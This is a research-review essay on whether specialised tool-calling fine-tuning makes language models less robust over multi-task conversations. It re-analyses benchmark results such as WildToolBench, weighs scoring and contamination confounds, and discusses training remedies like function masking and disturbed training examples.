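| xLAM-2-8b | Specialised | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| xLAM-2-32b | Specialised | 25.5 | 20.9 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | Specialised | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 3.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 12.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | General | 21.5 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 82.0 | 55.9 |

(Some averages in the same table don't add up. xLAM-2-70b's two search scores of 15% and 17% appear as an average of 13%, for instance. The averages shown here do.)

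Jin and colleagues conclude from these results that specialised models fail almost completely at such tasks. This is true of Hammer2.1-7B, but its score of zero on every part again raises the question of whether the test could parse its answers. The xLAM models score far below GPT-5.4, but so do the general models of similar size. xLAM-2-8b scores slightly higher than Llama 3.1 8B on both tasks, while xLAM-2-32b beats Qwen3-32B on one task and trails it on the other.

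## Is specialisation the cause, or model size and test design?

By the fourth task in WildToolBench, the leading closed general models keep 63% to 70% of their first-task accuracy, while the leading specialised models keep 52% to 62%. Tool-call training does not seem to explain the difference, because the benchmark also includes some of the general models that the specialised ones were built from, and those lose about as much accuracy as their specialised versions, or more.

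### What the causal claim requires

The claim is that fine-tuning for tool calls makes a model less robust than it would otherwise be. Testing it means comparing a specialised model with the same model without that training. If $H$ is accuracy in the hard setting and $D$ is the robustness drop, as in the first section, the two quantities of interest are

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{specialised}} - H_{\text{base}} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta D = D_{\text{specialised}} - D_{\text{base}}.$$

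A negative $\Delta H$ means the training made the model worse at hard conversations. If only $\Delta D$ is positive, the model's score drops further from its starting point than the base model's does, but it may still score higher than the base model on hard conversations.

Comparing ToolACE2-8B with o1 gives neither quantity. They probably differ greatly in size, and also differ in base model, release date, and the amount and kind of training. Any of these differences could explain why o1 does better on the fourth task.

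The label "specialised" also covers very different models. *xLAM* (2024) describes a general-purpose agent series built on Mixtral Instruct and two function-calling models built on DeepSeek-Coder. The later xLAM-2 models are built on Llama and Qwen2.5. When Yu and colleagues hid earlier calls, the older xLAM-7B got 14.5% of single-call tasks right and xLAM-2-8B got 49.2%. Both are specialised Salesforce models of almost the same size, so something else must account for the 35-point gap.

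### Specialised models and their relatives in WildToolBench

Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *APIGen-MT* that they trained the xLAM-2 models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Of these, only Qwen2.5 comes in a 32-billion-parameter size, so xLAM-2-32B must be based on Qwen2.5-32B. xLAM-2-3B is probably based on Qwen2.5-3B, because Salesforce puts "Llama" in the names of the 8B and 70B models but not in this one. The Hammer2.1 models seem to be based on the coding versions of Qwen2.5, so the ordinary instruction-tuned versions are closely related to them but are not their exact bases.

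The table gives Yu and colleagues' results for these models, in per cent, with the drop in percentage points. "Session" is session accuracy.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 4 | Drop | Session | Single-call tasks | No-tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | 69.1 | 39.8 | 29.3 | 5.9 | 53.9 | 82.8 |
| xLAM-2-32B | 69.5 | 38.7 | 30.9 | 8.2 | 60.9 | 69.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 64.1 | 33.2 | 30.9 | 4.3 | 52.7 | 73.0 |
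| Hammer2.1-7B | 61.7 | 38.3 | 23.4 | 4.7 | 40.2 | 94.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 55.9 | 30.9 | 25.0 | 4.3 | 48.8 | 73.8 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 43.0 | 27.7 | 15.2 | 1.2 | 52.3 | 57.0 |
| Hammer2.1-3B | 34.8 | 31.6 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 32.8 | 91.0 |
| **Qwen2.5-0.5B** | 43.8 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 0.8 | 23.8 | 82.0 |
| Hammer2.1-0.5B | 25.4 | 21.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 86.7 |

The 32-billion-parameter pair is the best test in the table, because Qwen2.5-32B is known to be xLAM-2-32B's base model and the two score almost the same on the first task. Of 256 first tasks, xLAM-2-32B gets 178 right and Qwen2.5-32B gets 177. On the fourth task, they get 99 and 102 right. The specialised model's accuracy therefore falls by 1.6 percentage points more, but it completes 21 whole conversations, compared with 15 for its base. Both differences are well within what chance could produce.

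However, this comparison of two models doesn't rule out a moderate effect. If the four scores came from separate samples, the specialised model's extra loss would have a 95% interval from about −10 to 13 points.

C³-Bench also gives Qwen2.5-32B the same multi-tool score, 32.03%, that WildToolBench gives Qwen2.5-72B, so one of the papers may have swapped the two models. A swap would hardly change the comparison. The row labelled 72B drops 29.7 points, from 70.7% to 41.0%, and has a session accuracy of 6.3%.

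At the smaller sizes, every specialised model has a smaller drop than its general-purpose relative. For the models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, this is weak evidence of robustness, because they start 13 to 21 points lower and so have less room to fall. On the fourth task, none of the five specialised models differs from its relative by more than chance would explain. The small specialised models start well behind their relatives and almost catch up, whereas they should start level and then fall behind if specialisation mainly damaged multi-task ability.

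### What training did change

The clearest difference within the 32-billion-parameter pair is in the tasks that need no tool. xLAM-2-32B gets 69.9% of these right and its base gets 82.8%, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The possible swap of the two Qwen rows doesn't affect this comparison, because both have the same score here. xLAM-2-3B similarly scores lower than its base, with 57.0% against 73.8%.

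Hammer2.1-7B shows the opposite pattern. It gets 94.9% of the no-tool tasks right, against 73.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, but does worse on single calls. Averaged over the three task types that require a tool call or a question, Hammer2.1-7B scores 30.9% and Qwen2.5-7B 35.7%. So its small drop over the four tasks is due in good part to its tendency not to call tools.

ToolACE2-8B and xLAM-2-8B are both specialised models built on Llama 3.1 8B, and both have 62.1% accuracy on single-call tasks. On no-tool tasks, however, ToolACE2-8B scores 84.4% and xLAM-2-8B 54.3%. ToolACE2-8B also does better when it has to ask for missing information, scoring 34.0% compared with 24.2%. Since the two models share a base and a size, the most likely explanation for these gaps is their training data, although differences in how the test ran them could contribute.

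In these results, some specialisation recipes seem to make a model call tools too readily, and others seem to make it call them too rarely, so it is hard to treat specialisation as a single cause with a single effect.

### The Llama scores look like a format failure

The Llama models appear to offer the strongest evidence for specialisation. Yu and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B gets 18.0% of first tasks and 11.3% of fourth tasks right, and never completes a conversation. xLAM-2-70B, which Salesforce built on a Llama model of the same size, gets 64.1% and 36.7%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scores 25.4% and 11.3%, against 72.3% and 39.8% for ToolACE2-8B.

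But the Llama scores are too low to believe. The 70-billion-parameter model gets 3.5% of single-call tasks right, and the smaller ones get at most one of 256 right. Other tests show that models in this family can call tools. *APIGen* (2024) reports 83.9% accuracy for the older Llama 3 70B on the first version of BFCL, close to the 85.7% for the specialised xLAM-7B. Llama 3.3 70B scores 85.1% on curated BFCL requests in Hao and colleagues' 2025 results.

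Larger models are not consistently more accurate. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gets 14.1% of all tasks right, and the 1-billion-parameter one gets 15.4%. In the Qwen2.5 family, however, accuracy rises from 31.4% at half a billion parameters to 53.0% at 32 billion.

The types of error suggest that the scoring program may have failed to recognise the Llama models' tool calls and counted them as ordinary text. Between 62% and 80% of these models' errors were scored as refusals, meaning that the model gave an ordinary reply when it should have called a tool, compared with 11% for Qwen2.5-7B. The three smaller Llama models have no recorded errors in the choice of tool or the arguments, whereas a model that was calling tools badly would sometimes choose the wrong one or enter the wrong date.

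Multi-Mission Tool Bench, an earlier test by Yu and colleagues, supports this. Its tasks were largely the same as WildToolBench's, but Llama 3.3 70B got 29.3% of the single-call tasks right, over eight times its WildToolBench score. It got only 19.9% of the no-tool tasks right, compared with 52.7% in WildToolBench. The earlier test also hid previous calls from the models, which probably lowered their scores, since showing those calls improved the accuracy of every model in C³-Bench's printed comparison. The fall in Llama 3.3 70B's single-call accuracy therefore probably reflects a change in how the researchers ran the model.

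WildToolBench lists all four models as Llama 3.3, but Meta released its 1- and 3-billion-parameter text models as Llama 3.2. Each Llama specialist's exact base model may therefore be missing from the results.

None of this proves a parsing failure, but someone could confirm one by searching the published answers for calls that the scorer missed. Until someone checks, the gap of more than 40 points between Llama and the specialised models built on it shouldn't count as evidence for or against specialisation.

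### Comparing models of the same size

WildToolBench has no usable Llama scores, so the 8-billion-parameter specialists can't be compared with their base models there. Comparing them with other general models of about the same size can still show whether they are unusually fragile.

The four specialised models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (ToolACE2-8B, Watt-8B, xLAM-2-8B and Hammer2.1-7B) get an average of 63.9% of first tasks and 36.9% of fourth tasks right. The general models of this size, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B (with reasoning off and on), average 67.7% and 37.4%. The specialists complete 5.5% of conversations and the general models 6.5%, a difference of about three conversations in 256.

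So at this size there is little sign that specialists are weaker. The Qwen3 runs use a newer generation of model than the specialists were built on, which if anything should favour the general group. But three runs of two general models are a small sample.

Model size explains some of the accuracy gap between the specialists and the leading models, but perhaps not why the specialists' accuracy falls more steeply over a conversation. In the Qwen2.5 family, fourth-task accuracy generally rises with size, from 25.4% at 0.5 billion parameters to 41.0% at 72 billion, though the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models tie at 30.9%. The share of first-task accuracy that a model keeps by the fourth task hardly changes with size. It is 58% for the smallest model, 52% at 7 billion parameters, and 58% at 14, 32 and 72 billion.

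The closed models keep 63% to 70%, so they must have some other advantage. Their developers may have trained them more on long conversations, or differently in some other way, but don't publish enough detail to tell.

Size seems to help models cope with frequent switches between types of task, which did less harm to larger Qwen2.5 models than to smaller ones when Yu and colleagues compared them in C³-Bench. Specialised models were the most sensitive group in that test, and most of them were small, so their sensitivity may be partly due to their size.

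### Which decline did Multi-Mission Tool Bench find?

One published result seems to contradict the comparisons above. In Multi-Mission Tool Bench, Yu and colleagues compared the specialised Hammer2.1 series with the general-purpose Qwen2.5 series. They report that accuracy rises with model size and that the specialised models show "a faster decline in accuracy", and say explaining this needs more research.

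The comparison plots accuracy against model size, so this decline must be from larger models to smaller ones, not over the course of a conversation. The drop in accuracy as the number of tasks grows comes from the paper's separate test of seven models, which has all the problems of comparing small specialists with large general models.

WildToolBench's results for the same two families show how different the two kinds of decline are. Accuracies are in per cent and drops in percentage points.

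| Size | Qwen2.5, all tasks | Hammer2.1, all tasks | Qwen2.5, drop from task 1 to 4 | Hammer2.1, drop from task 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 45.0 | 46.9 | 30.9 | 23.4 |
| 3B | 40.4 | 38.4 | 25.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.5B | 31.4 | 25.5 | 18.4 | 3.9 |

Hammer2.1 scores about 21 points lower with half a billion parameters than with 7 billion, and Qwen2.5 scores about 14 points lower. But over a conversation of four tasks, Hammer2.1's score falls less than Qwen2.5's at every size. A steep decline as models get smaller is therefore not evidence of a steep decline over a conversation.

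The smallest Hammer models hardly call tools. Hammer2.1-1.5B gets only 1.6% of multi-tool tasks right, while Qwen2.5-1.5B gets 13.3%. Very small models may not have enough capacity to learn a narrow skill without losing others, or the smallest Hammer models may have had trouble with the test's format. The published figures fit either explanation.

### How the way a test is run can favour one kind of model

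In WildToolBench, Yu and colleagues used each model's native format for tool calls instead of describing the tools and the required format in an ordinary prompt. This is sensible because developers would normally use the native format too, and it lets each model work in a familiar way. However, it also means that the models don't all receive the same instructions.

In C³-Bench, Yu and colleagues used a model's own function-calling interface if it had one and a general prompt if it didn't. The prompt tells the model to ask the user for missing information and to reply in ordinary language when no tool fits, which are two of the abilities being tested. Models tested through their own interface may not have received the same advice, and the paper doesn't say which models received the prompt.

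A limit on answer length could also distort the comparison. The researchers capped each output at 512 tokens for open models without an official online service. A specialist that writes only a short call would rarely reach the cap, but a reasoning model might reach it before making its call. In C³-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 603 tokens per task, compared with 111 for DeepSeek-V3. Any reasoning models run under the cap may have done worse than they would in normal use.

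Changing only the notation can shift a score by more than any gap in the tables above, except the suspect Llama gaps. In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) gave models tool descriptions and results in TOON instead of the usual JSON. TOON is a compact notation that replaces most of JSON's brackets and quotation marks with indentation and tables. The models still had to write their calls in JSON. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy fell from 89% to 53% on BFCL's curated items, but rose by 13 points on another tool-calling benchmark.

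When models also had to write their calls in TOON, errors could spread through a conversation. If the program couldn't parse a call, the model had to try again, which added another round of text to the input. A drop in performance over several turns can therefore begin with a parsing failure. Kutschka and Geiger tested no specialised tool-calling models, so their results don't show whether specialised or general-purpose models are affected more.

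Hammer2.1-3B may have had this kind of problem. In C³-Bench, with earlier calls hidden, it got 36.3% of single-task conversations and 28.9% of two-task conversations right. When it could see the calls from the first task, its accuracy on the second rose to 46.5%. Over all conversations, its accuracy on single-call tasks rose from 9.4% to 32.8%. The earlier calls may have shown the model the right format, or the model may simply have copied them. Either way, its low first-task score in WildToolBench is weak evidence of whether it can choose the right tool.

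### When the training data resemble the test

A specialised model can also seem fragile because an earlier test overstated its ability. Prabhakar and colleagues generated xLAM-2's training conversations inside τ-bench, the forerunner of the τ²-bench customer-service test. They mapped which of τ-bench's tools could supply information to which others, then followed paths through this map to create realistic sequences of calls. A language model wrote a customer request for each sequence, using the benchmark's data and company rules. Programs checked that the calls ran and obeyed the rules, and a panel of models judged whether the request made sense.

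Next, one model played the customer and another, such as GPT-4o, played the assistant. The researchers kept a conversation only if the simulated database ended in the correct state and the customer received the right information.

This is a careful way to make training data, and many businesses would want a model trained with their own tools. Prabhakar and colleagues report that the larger xLAM-2 models beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on τ-bench and BFCL. But although the τ-bench tasks may have been new, xLAM-2 had already been trained with the benchmark's tools and rules.

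On WildToolBench, which has different tools and less orderly conversations, GPT-4o gets 54.9% of tasks right and xLAM-2-70B gets 48.7%. Part of the change between the two sets of results may come from the specialised model losing its advantage on familiar tools, rather than breaking down in realistic conditions. Practice on similar material raises the clean score, which makes the robustness drop larger even if accuracy in the hard setting stays the same.

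### The experiment that would settle the matter

The strongest causal evidence so far comes from studies that each retrained one base model in different ways. Kovalenko and Redchych showed that training Qwen3-4B on one set of tool-calling examples made it worse at recognising irrelevant tools, and Zhou and colleagues' imitation-trained model almost stopped retrying after errors. The training must have caused both losses, unless they were due to chance in a single training run. But both studies compared the specialised versions with the original base model, so any narrow further training might have done similar damage, even without tools.

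A decisive experiment would start from one base model and make four versions of it:

| Version | Further training |
|---|---|
| Control | None beyond a short set of format examples |
| General | Ordinary conversations and instructions |
| Mixed | Half ordinary conversations, half tool calls |
| Specialised | Tool calls only |

The last three versions would have the same training settings and number of training tokens. All four would get the same format examples, so that none failed merely because a program couldn't parse its calls. The researchers would train each version several times with different random seeds, since a single run may be unusually good or bad. Repeating the experiment with a second base model and at two or three sizes would show whether specialisation harms small models more.

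The tests would use tools that appear in none of the training data. They would give each version single requests, linked tasks, disturbed tools and requests that no tool can meet. Each version would receive two scores, one that counts only calls in the exact format and one that also counts equivalent calls.

The multi-task test needs to separate two effects that are combined in WildToolBench, whose later tasks both follow a longer conversation and omit more details. Each task should appear in three forms: alone with all its details, at the end of a conversation with all its details, and at the end of a conversation in its natural, shortened wording. The difference in results between the first two forms would measure the effect of a longer conversation, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of having to look back for information.

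If specialisation is the cause, the specialised version should lose more accuracy than the general version and end up less accurate, with the mixed version between them. If the general version does equally badly, the cause is further training of any kind. If all four lose about the same amount, researchers should examine model size, the base model or the test itself to explain the gap between specialists and leading general models.

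The experiment would need more conversations than WildToolBench has. A difference between two drops combines four scores, so with $n$ separate conversations behind each score, its standard error is at most

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.25}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 256 conversations, that is about six points. The researchers would need about 3,100 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, or fewer if they compared the versions conversation by conversation.

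Much of the material already exists. Prabhakar and colleagues have released 5,000 of their training conversations, and the Qwen2.5 models are free to download. The main expense would be the additional test conversations, because human experts had to check and rewrite the ones in WildToolBench.

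## Which training changes make specialised models more robust?

Most published remedies change the training examples and keep the same model and training method. Hiding tool names helps a model use unfamiliar tools, and training on perturbed examples helps it handle misleading labels and failed calls. Training on whole conversations improves the choice of tools over several turns. But neither of the two available comparisons with an untrained base model shows a clear gain in conversations completed without a mistake.

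### Hiding the names of tools

Lin and colleagues built Hammer around function masking, which removes the clues that a model could otherwise memorise. In the weather example, masking replaces the names `get_current_weather`, `location` and `unit` with random strings, so the training example might offer a tool called `xq7fa` with inputs `b3k` and `p0z`. The descriptions still explain that the tool gets the current weather and that the first input is a city. The reference answer changes to match:

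`xq7fa(b3k="Tokyo, JP")`

Lin and colleagues also randomise the inputs' default values and write them into the descriptions, so the model can produce the right answer only by reading the descriptions. This happens during training, so developers can keep ordinary names in the finished product.

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B on the Seal-Tools training set several times, masking a different share of the examples each time to find out how much masking works best. They tested each version on Seal-Tools and on API-Bank, whose tools it had not seen. Heavy masking slowed learning on Seal-Tools but improved results on API-Bank. The slower learning matters little if the product will have different tools from those used in training, but a developer with a small, fixed set of tools has less reason to mask them.

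The full Hammer recipe combines masking with extra examples of irrelevant tools, so its results don't show how much masking alone contributes. Hammer models built on DeepSeek-Coder average 70.9% at 1.3 billion parameters and 74.9% at 7 billion on five tests outside BFCL, compared with 66.8% and 67.7% for xLAM models built on the same bases. But on the easier level of API-Bank, both Hammer models score lower than their xLAM counterparts, by 6.5 and 5.5 points.

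The gain is also smaller on a stronger base. Qwen2-7B's score rose by about 15 points when Lin and colleagues trained it on xLAM's data (see the section on unfamiliar tools). Hammer-7B, built on the same base, averages 76.2%, only about two points more than the xLAM-trained model. Most of the improvement on these tests therefore comes from ordinary tool-call training. Masking should matter more when a tool's name is misleading or meaningless, as in the scrambled-names experiment.

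Lin and colleagues score individual calls, so their results don't show whether masking helps when one conversation contains several tasks. Yu and colleagues' results for the later Hammer2.1 models don't show this either, because Hammer2.1-7B's small drop came partly from its tendency not to call tools.

### How many refusals to include

While training on xLAM's data, Lin and colleagues noticed that their models got better at calling tools but worse at declining when no tool fitted. To give the models some practice at making no call, they took 7,500 of the training examples, removed the correct tool from each example's tool list, and changed the reference answer to an empty list.

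Lin and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2-1.5B on 10,000 examples each, varying the share with the correct tool removed, and tested each version on BFCL. As the share rose, the model declined irrelevant tools more reliably but made correct calls less often. Overall accuracy was highest at a share of about 10%. Hammer's 7,500 examples of this kind make up 11% of its full training set, which is close to the best share in that test.

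Lin and colleagues warn that the best share may differ for another model or dataset. It also depends on the test, because overall accuracy combines two abilities, one of which gets worse as the other improves. An assistant whose users often ask for things it can't do would benefit from more refusals than BFCL's mix of items suggests.

Training on more refusal examples doesn't always make a model better at declining. Hammer-7B declines 72.9% of BFCL's irrelevance items, fewer than xLAM-7B's 79.8%, although xLAM-7B had none of Hammer's extra refusal examples. Among the smallest models, Hammer-1.5B declines more than xLAM-1.3B, 72.2% against 61.2%. The tools left on the list in each example also matter, which is why Kovalenko and Redchych's near-miss examples use tools that look suitable.

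### Training on disturbed examples

Zhou and colleagues' training recipe, ToolRL-DR, applies domain randomisation to tool calling. Engineers who train robots in simulation often use this technique, varying the friction, weights and lighting at random so that the real world is less likely to differ from everything the robot has practised on.

One training recipe started from Qwen2.5-3B and kept ToolRL's code, rewards and settings, but replaced its 4,000 clean examples with a similar number of disturbed ones, spread evenly over 16 of the 22 disturbances in AgentRobustBench. The 16 cover altered wording, duplicate tools and misleading labels. The other six are runtime errors, which appear only after the model has made a call, so a fixed set of written examples can't contain them. A second version kept about half of the examples clean.

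The amount of training is about the same as before, so the main extra work is preparing the examples. Simple rules can add duplicate tools, but rewording a request or adding realistic typing errors requires another language model.

The table compares both versions with the base model and ordinary ToolRL. The figures are accuracies in per cent, some calculated from the published drops.

| Items | Base | ToolRL, clean examples | Half disturbed | All disturbed |
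|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 60.8 | 63.8 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
| Altered wording | 59.4 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Duplicate tools | 41.3 | 49.5 | 50.6 | 49.6 |
| Misleading labels | 16.2 | 18.8 | 29.4 | 31.2 |
| Runtime errors | 37.1 | 32.3 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| All disturbed items | 39.0 | 40.4 | 46.1 | 46.3 |

Training a 3-billion-parameter model only on disturbed examples raises its accuracy on disturbed items from 40.4% to 46.3%, without a measurable loss on undisturbed ones. That puts it within one percentage point of MUA-RL-14B, a specialised model more than four times its size, and about four points below o4-mini.

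Training on disturbed examples shrinks the drop under runtime errors from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although the training included no such errors. Zhou and colleagues call this their most surprising finding and describe it as closing about 27% of the gap. But the base model's drop was only 23.7 points before any tool training, so by this measure the disturbed examples mainly undo the harm done by ToolRL's clean examples. The new model is still more accurate than the base model after errors, succeeding 41.2% of the time compared with 37.1%.

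Zhou and colleagues also report that a larger share of disturbed training examples brings smaller drops. This holds for misleading labels, but not for altered wording, where the half-disturbed version has the largest drop of the three RL-trained models, or for runtime errors, where the two versions have equal drops. A developer could keep half of the clean examples and lose almost nothing overall.

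Part of the gain on misleading labels comes from training on the same kinds of label that appear in the test. Zhou and colleagues trained one version only on altered wording and duplicate tools, and it scored 23.0% on misleading labels, compared with 18.8% for ordinary ToolRL. Including misleading labels in a training set of the same size raised accuracy to 30.3%. Roughly a third of the improvement therefore carries over from training on other disturbances. Some of the rest may be of little use outside the benchmark, because two of its kinds of label item are questionable.

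### Does the model really learn to try again?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement after runtime errors to a more persistent retry policy, meaning that the model has become less likely to give up. Their failure counts can be used to test this explanation. The numbers below cover all 1,194 runtime items.

| After the error | ToolRL, clean examples | All disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct second call | 386 | 492 |
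| Wrong second call | 428 | 462 |
| No second call | 380 | 240 |

The model trained on disturbed examples makes a second call in 954 cases, compared with 814 for ordinary ToolRL, and its second calls are slightly more accurate, at 52% against 47%. Together, these differences produce 106 more correct second calls. At ordinary ToolRL's accuracy, 954 attempts would have produced about 452 correct calls, so around 66 of the extra successes come from trying more often and around 40 from better accuracy.

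It is less clear why training on confusing requests and tool lists would make a model persistent, since none of those examples contains a failed call. Zhou and colleagues offer an interpretation but do not test it directly. Each recipe's results also come from a single trained model, though it is somewhat reassuring that two models trained on different mixtures of disturbed examples improved by almost the same amount.

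Persistence isn't always useful, either, since the benchmark also rewards pointless retries, such as those after rejected credentials.

The model still fails after most runtime errors and picks the wrong tool in more than two-thirds of cases with misleading labels. It handles duplicate tools no better than ordinary ToolRL does, even though six of the 16 training disturbances concern added tools. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a small model lacks the capacity to tell the duplicates apart. MUA-RL-32B loses no accuracy on the duplicate-tool items, which is consistent with that explanation, but the 8-billion-parameter models lose about as much as the 3-billion-parameter ones.

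For runtime errors, Zhou and colleagues propose RL in which tools sometimes fail and the reward accounts for retries, so the model would practise recovering from failures. They have tested ToolRL-DR only at 3 billion parameters and only on single-turn tasks, so its effect when one conversation contains several tasks is unknown.

### Training on whole conversations

Training on isolated requests doesn't teach a model to use a result from two turns ago. APIGen-MT, the method behind xLAM-2, teaches this with the simulated customer conversations described in the previous section. It plans the correct actions before each conversation begins, and language models review each plan and send faulty ones back for revision.

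Prabhakar and colleagues report that xLAM-2 models outperform GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on τ-bench and BFCL. They also report that the smaller xLAM-2 models beat larger rivals, particularly over several turns, and that the family is more consistent when researchers repeat a task. Consistency matters for a customer-service assistant, which has to handle the same kind of refund correctly every day.

Those advantages don't clearly carry over to the four-task conversations in WildToolBench. xLAM-2-32B completed a few more of these conversations than its base model, but the difference could be due to chance.

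Xu and colleagues trained more directly for conversations with several tasks. Their 4,500 training examples include 2,000 multi-turn conversations, which average about four and a half turns and contain one or more tasks. On the multi-turn part of ACEBench, whose tools were not in the training data, their model scored 65%, compared with 51% for its base, Qwen3-8B, and 52% for the same base trained on ToolRL's examples. ToolRL's data come from ToolACE, Hammer and xLAM, and according to Xu and colleagues, neither ToolACE nor xLAM includes multi-turn conversations with several tasks. The comparison suggests that training on such conversations helps, although the two datasets and training methods also differ in other ways.

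Xu and colleagues raised the score to 70% by using imitation first, on single requests and special cases, and then RL on the multi-turn conversations. RL on all the data from the start gave only 66%. GPT-4o still scored higher, at 77%. Imitation took about half an hour on one graphics processor (GPU), while the RL stage took about four hours on four GPUs, roughly 32 times as much computing. The scores show better multi-turn tool calling, but they don't separate first tasks from later ones or give the share of whole conversations completed.

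### Better turns, but few complete conversations

In a more detailed test, reported in *UniToolCall*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 390,000 examples, nearly all from ten public datasets. They also generated 2,937 new examples, split equally among single calls, several calls for one request, and multi-turn conversations.

Under a rule called anchor linkage, every user message after the first must include a specific value from the previous turn, such as a transaction number. If the model writing the conversation omits the value, it tries again under stricter instructions, and a program checks the new attempt. As a last resort, the program inserts the value itself. Without the rule, the conversations still read smoothly, but later requests often no longer depended on earlier ones. In a comparison of ten conversations with the rule and ten without, removing the rule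 barely changed the scores for general quality and sharply lowered only the linkage score, so a check for fluent dialogue would have missed the problem.

The test lists contained 20 tools each. On single-turn requests, the share with every tool chosen correctly rose from 63.3% for the base model to 93.0% after training. Over whole conversations, it was 0.0% both before and after training, even though this measure ignores the arguments. All the general models in the test, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Instant, also scored zero on whole conversations, except Qwen3-32B, which scored 8.3%.

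Training delays the model's first mistake in BFCL's multi-turn conversations, but the model still makes one before the end. After training, 50.0% of attempts were still free of mistakes by the second turn, compared with 3.3% for the base model.

Liang and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen3-8B on 979 examples each, which helps show how much the conversations themselves contribute. The table gives the average share of correctly chosen tools in multi-turn conversations.

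| Training examples | Number | Correct tools |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 25.8% |
| Single calls | 979 | 38.5% |
| Several calls for one request | 979 | 42.1% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 979 | 44.4% |
| Equal mixture of the three kinds | 979 | 39.6% |
| Sample of the public datasets | 979 | 47.9% |
| Full training set | 390,060 | 39.4% |

(The equal split in the mixture is an inference from how the researchers generated the data.)

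Training on multi-turn conversations adds 18.6 points, while training on single calls alone adds 12.7, about two-thirds as much. The gain from single calls may come from learning the format or from choosing better among 20 tools, neither of which depends much on remembering earlier turns.

Training on the full set gives a multi-turn score 8.5 points lower than training on 979 examples from its public part, but a far higher score on requests that need several calls. More tool-calling data may not keep improving multi-turn performance, so developers should measure it separately.

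Liang and colleagues compare each tool call with a fixed reference, so a model gets no credit for noticing a mistake and correcting it. They report results for later turns and whole conversations, but don't measure how well models recover from mistakes.

### Keeping the model's other abilities

Narrow training can also damage abilities unrelated to tools. *Pelican-VL 1.0* (2025), from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, describes a model that interprets images and plans actions for robots. The centre's researchers first fine-tuned it on a tool-calling dataset. It became much better at choosing functions and filling in their inputs, but lost so much general ability that it could handle only function-calling tasks.

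To fix this, they had GPT-4o write ordinary replies to messages that needed no function, and added these to the training data. This resembles Hammer's fix for irrelevant tools, except that the model learns to give a useful answer, while Hammer's examples contain only an empty list. Each added example requires one reply from a large model.

They then created training conversations from examples in xLAM's data in which one request needed several calls. They split each request into separate intentions and had GPT-4o rewrite these as a conversation that preserved the dependencies. They report that the model kept its general conversational ability after this training as well.

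*Pelican-VL 1.0* reports the loss and the repair without figures. After the repair, the model scored 90.2% on BFCL's curated requests and declined 85.4% of the irrelevance items. It scored only 29.8% on the multi-turn part, slightly below general models such as DeepSeek-V3 (33.0%). Without a score for the model before tool training, these figures don't show how much the new conversations helped. BFCL's multi-turn test puts several requests in one conversation, but few depend on earlier ones.

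Xu and colleagues found that their specialised model lost little general ability. It performed about as well as Qwen3-8B on most of their tests, which covered general knowledge, programming, school mathematics, multilingual mathematics and graduate-level science. It trailed GPT-4 in reasoning, which they attribute to GPT-4's size and broader training data.

The two findings may be compatible. A model can keep its knowledge of mathematics and still answer every casual remark with a function call, and exam questions might not detect that. The training also differed. Xu and colleagues used only 4,500 examples and LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of additional ones. That limits how much the model can change, so it may have preserved the older abilities. Neither study compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data or tests conversations that mix chat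 with tool calls, such as one where a user asks for a forecast, chats about the trip and then asks for a hotel.
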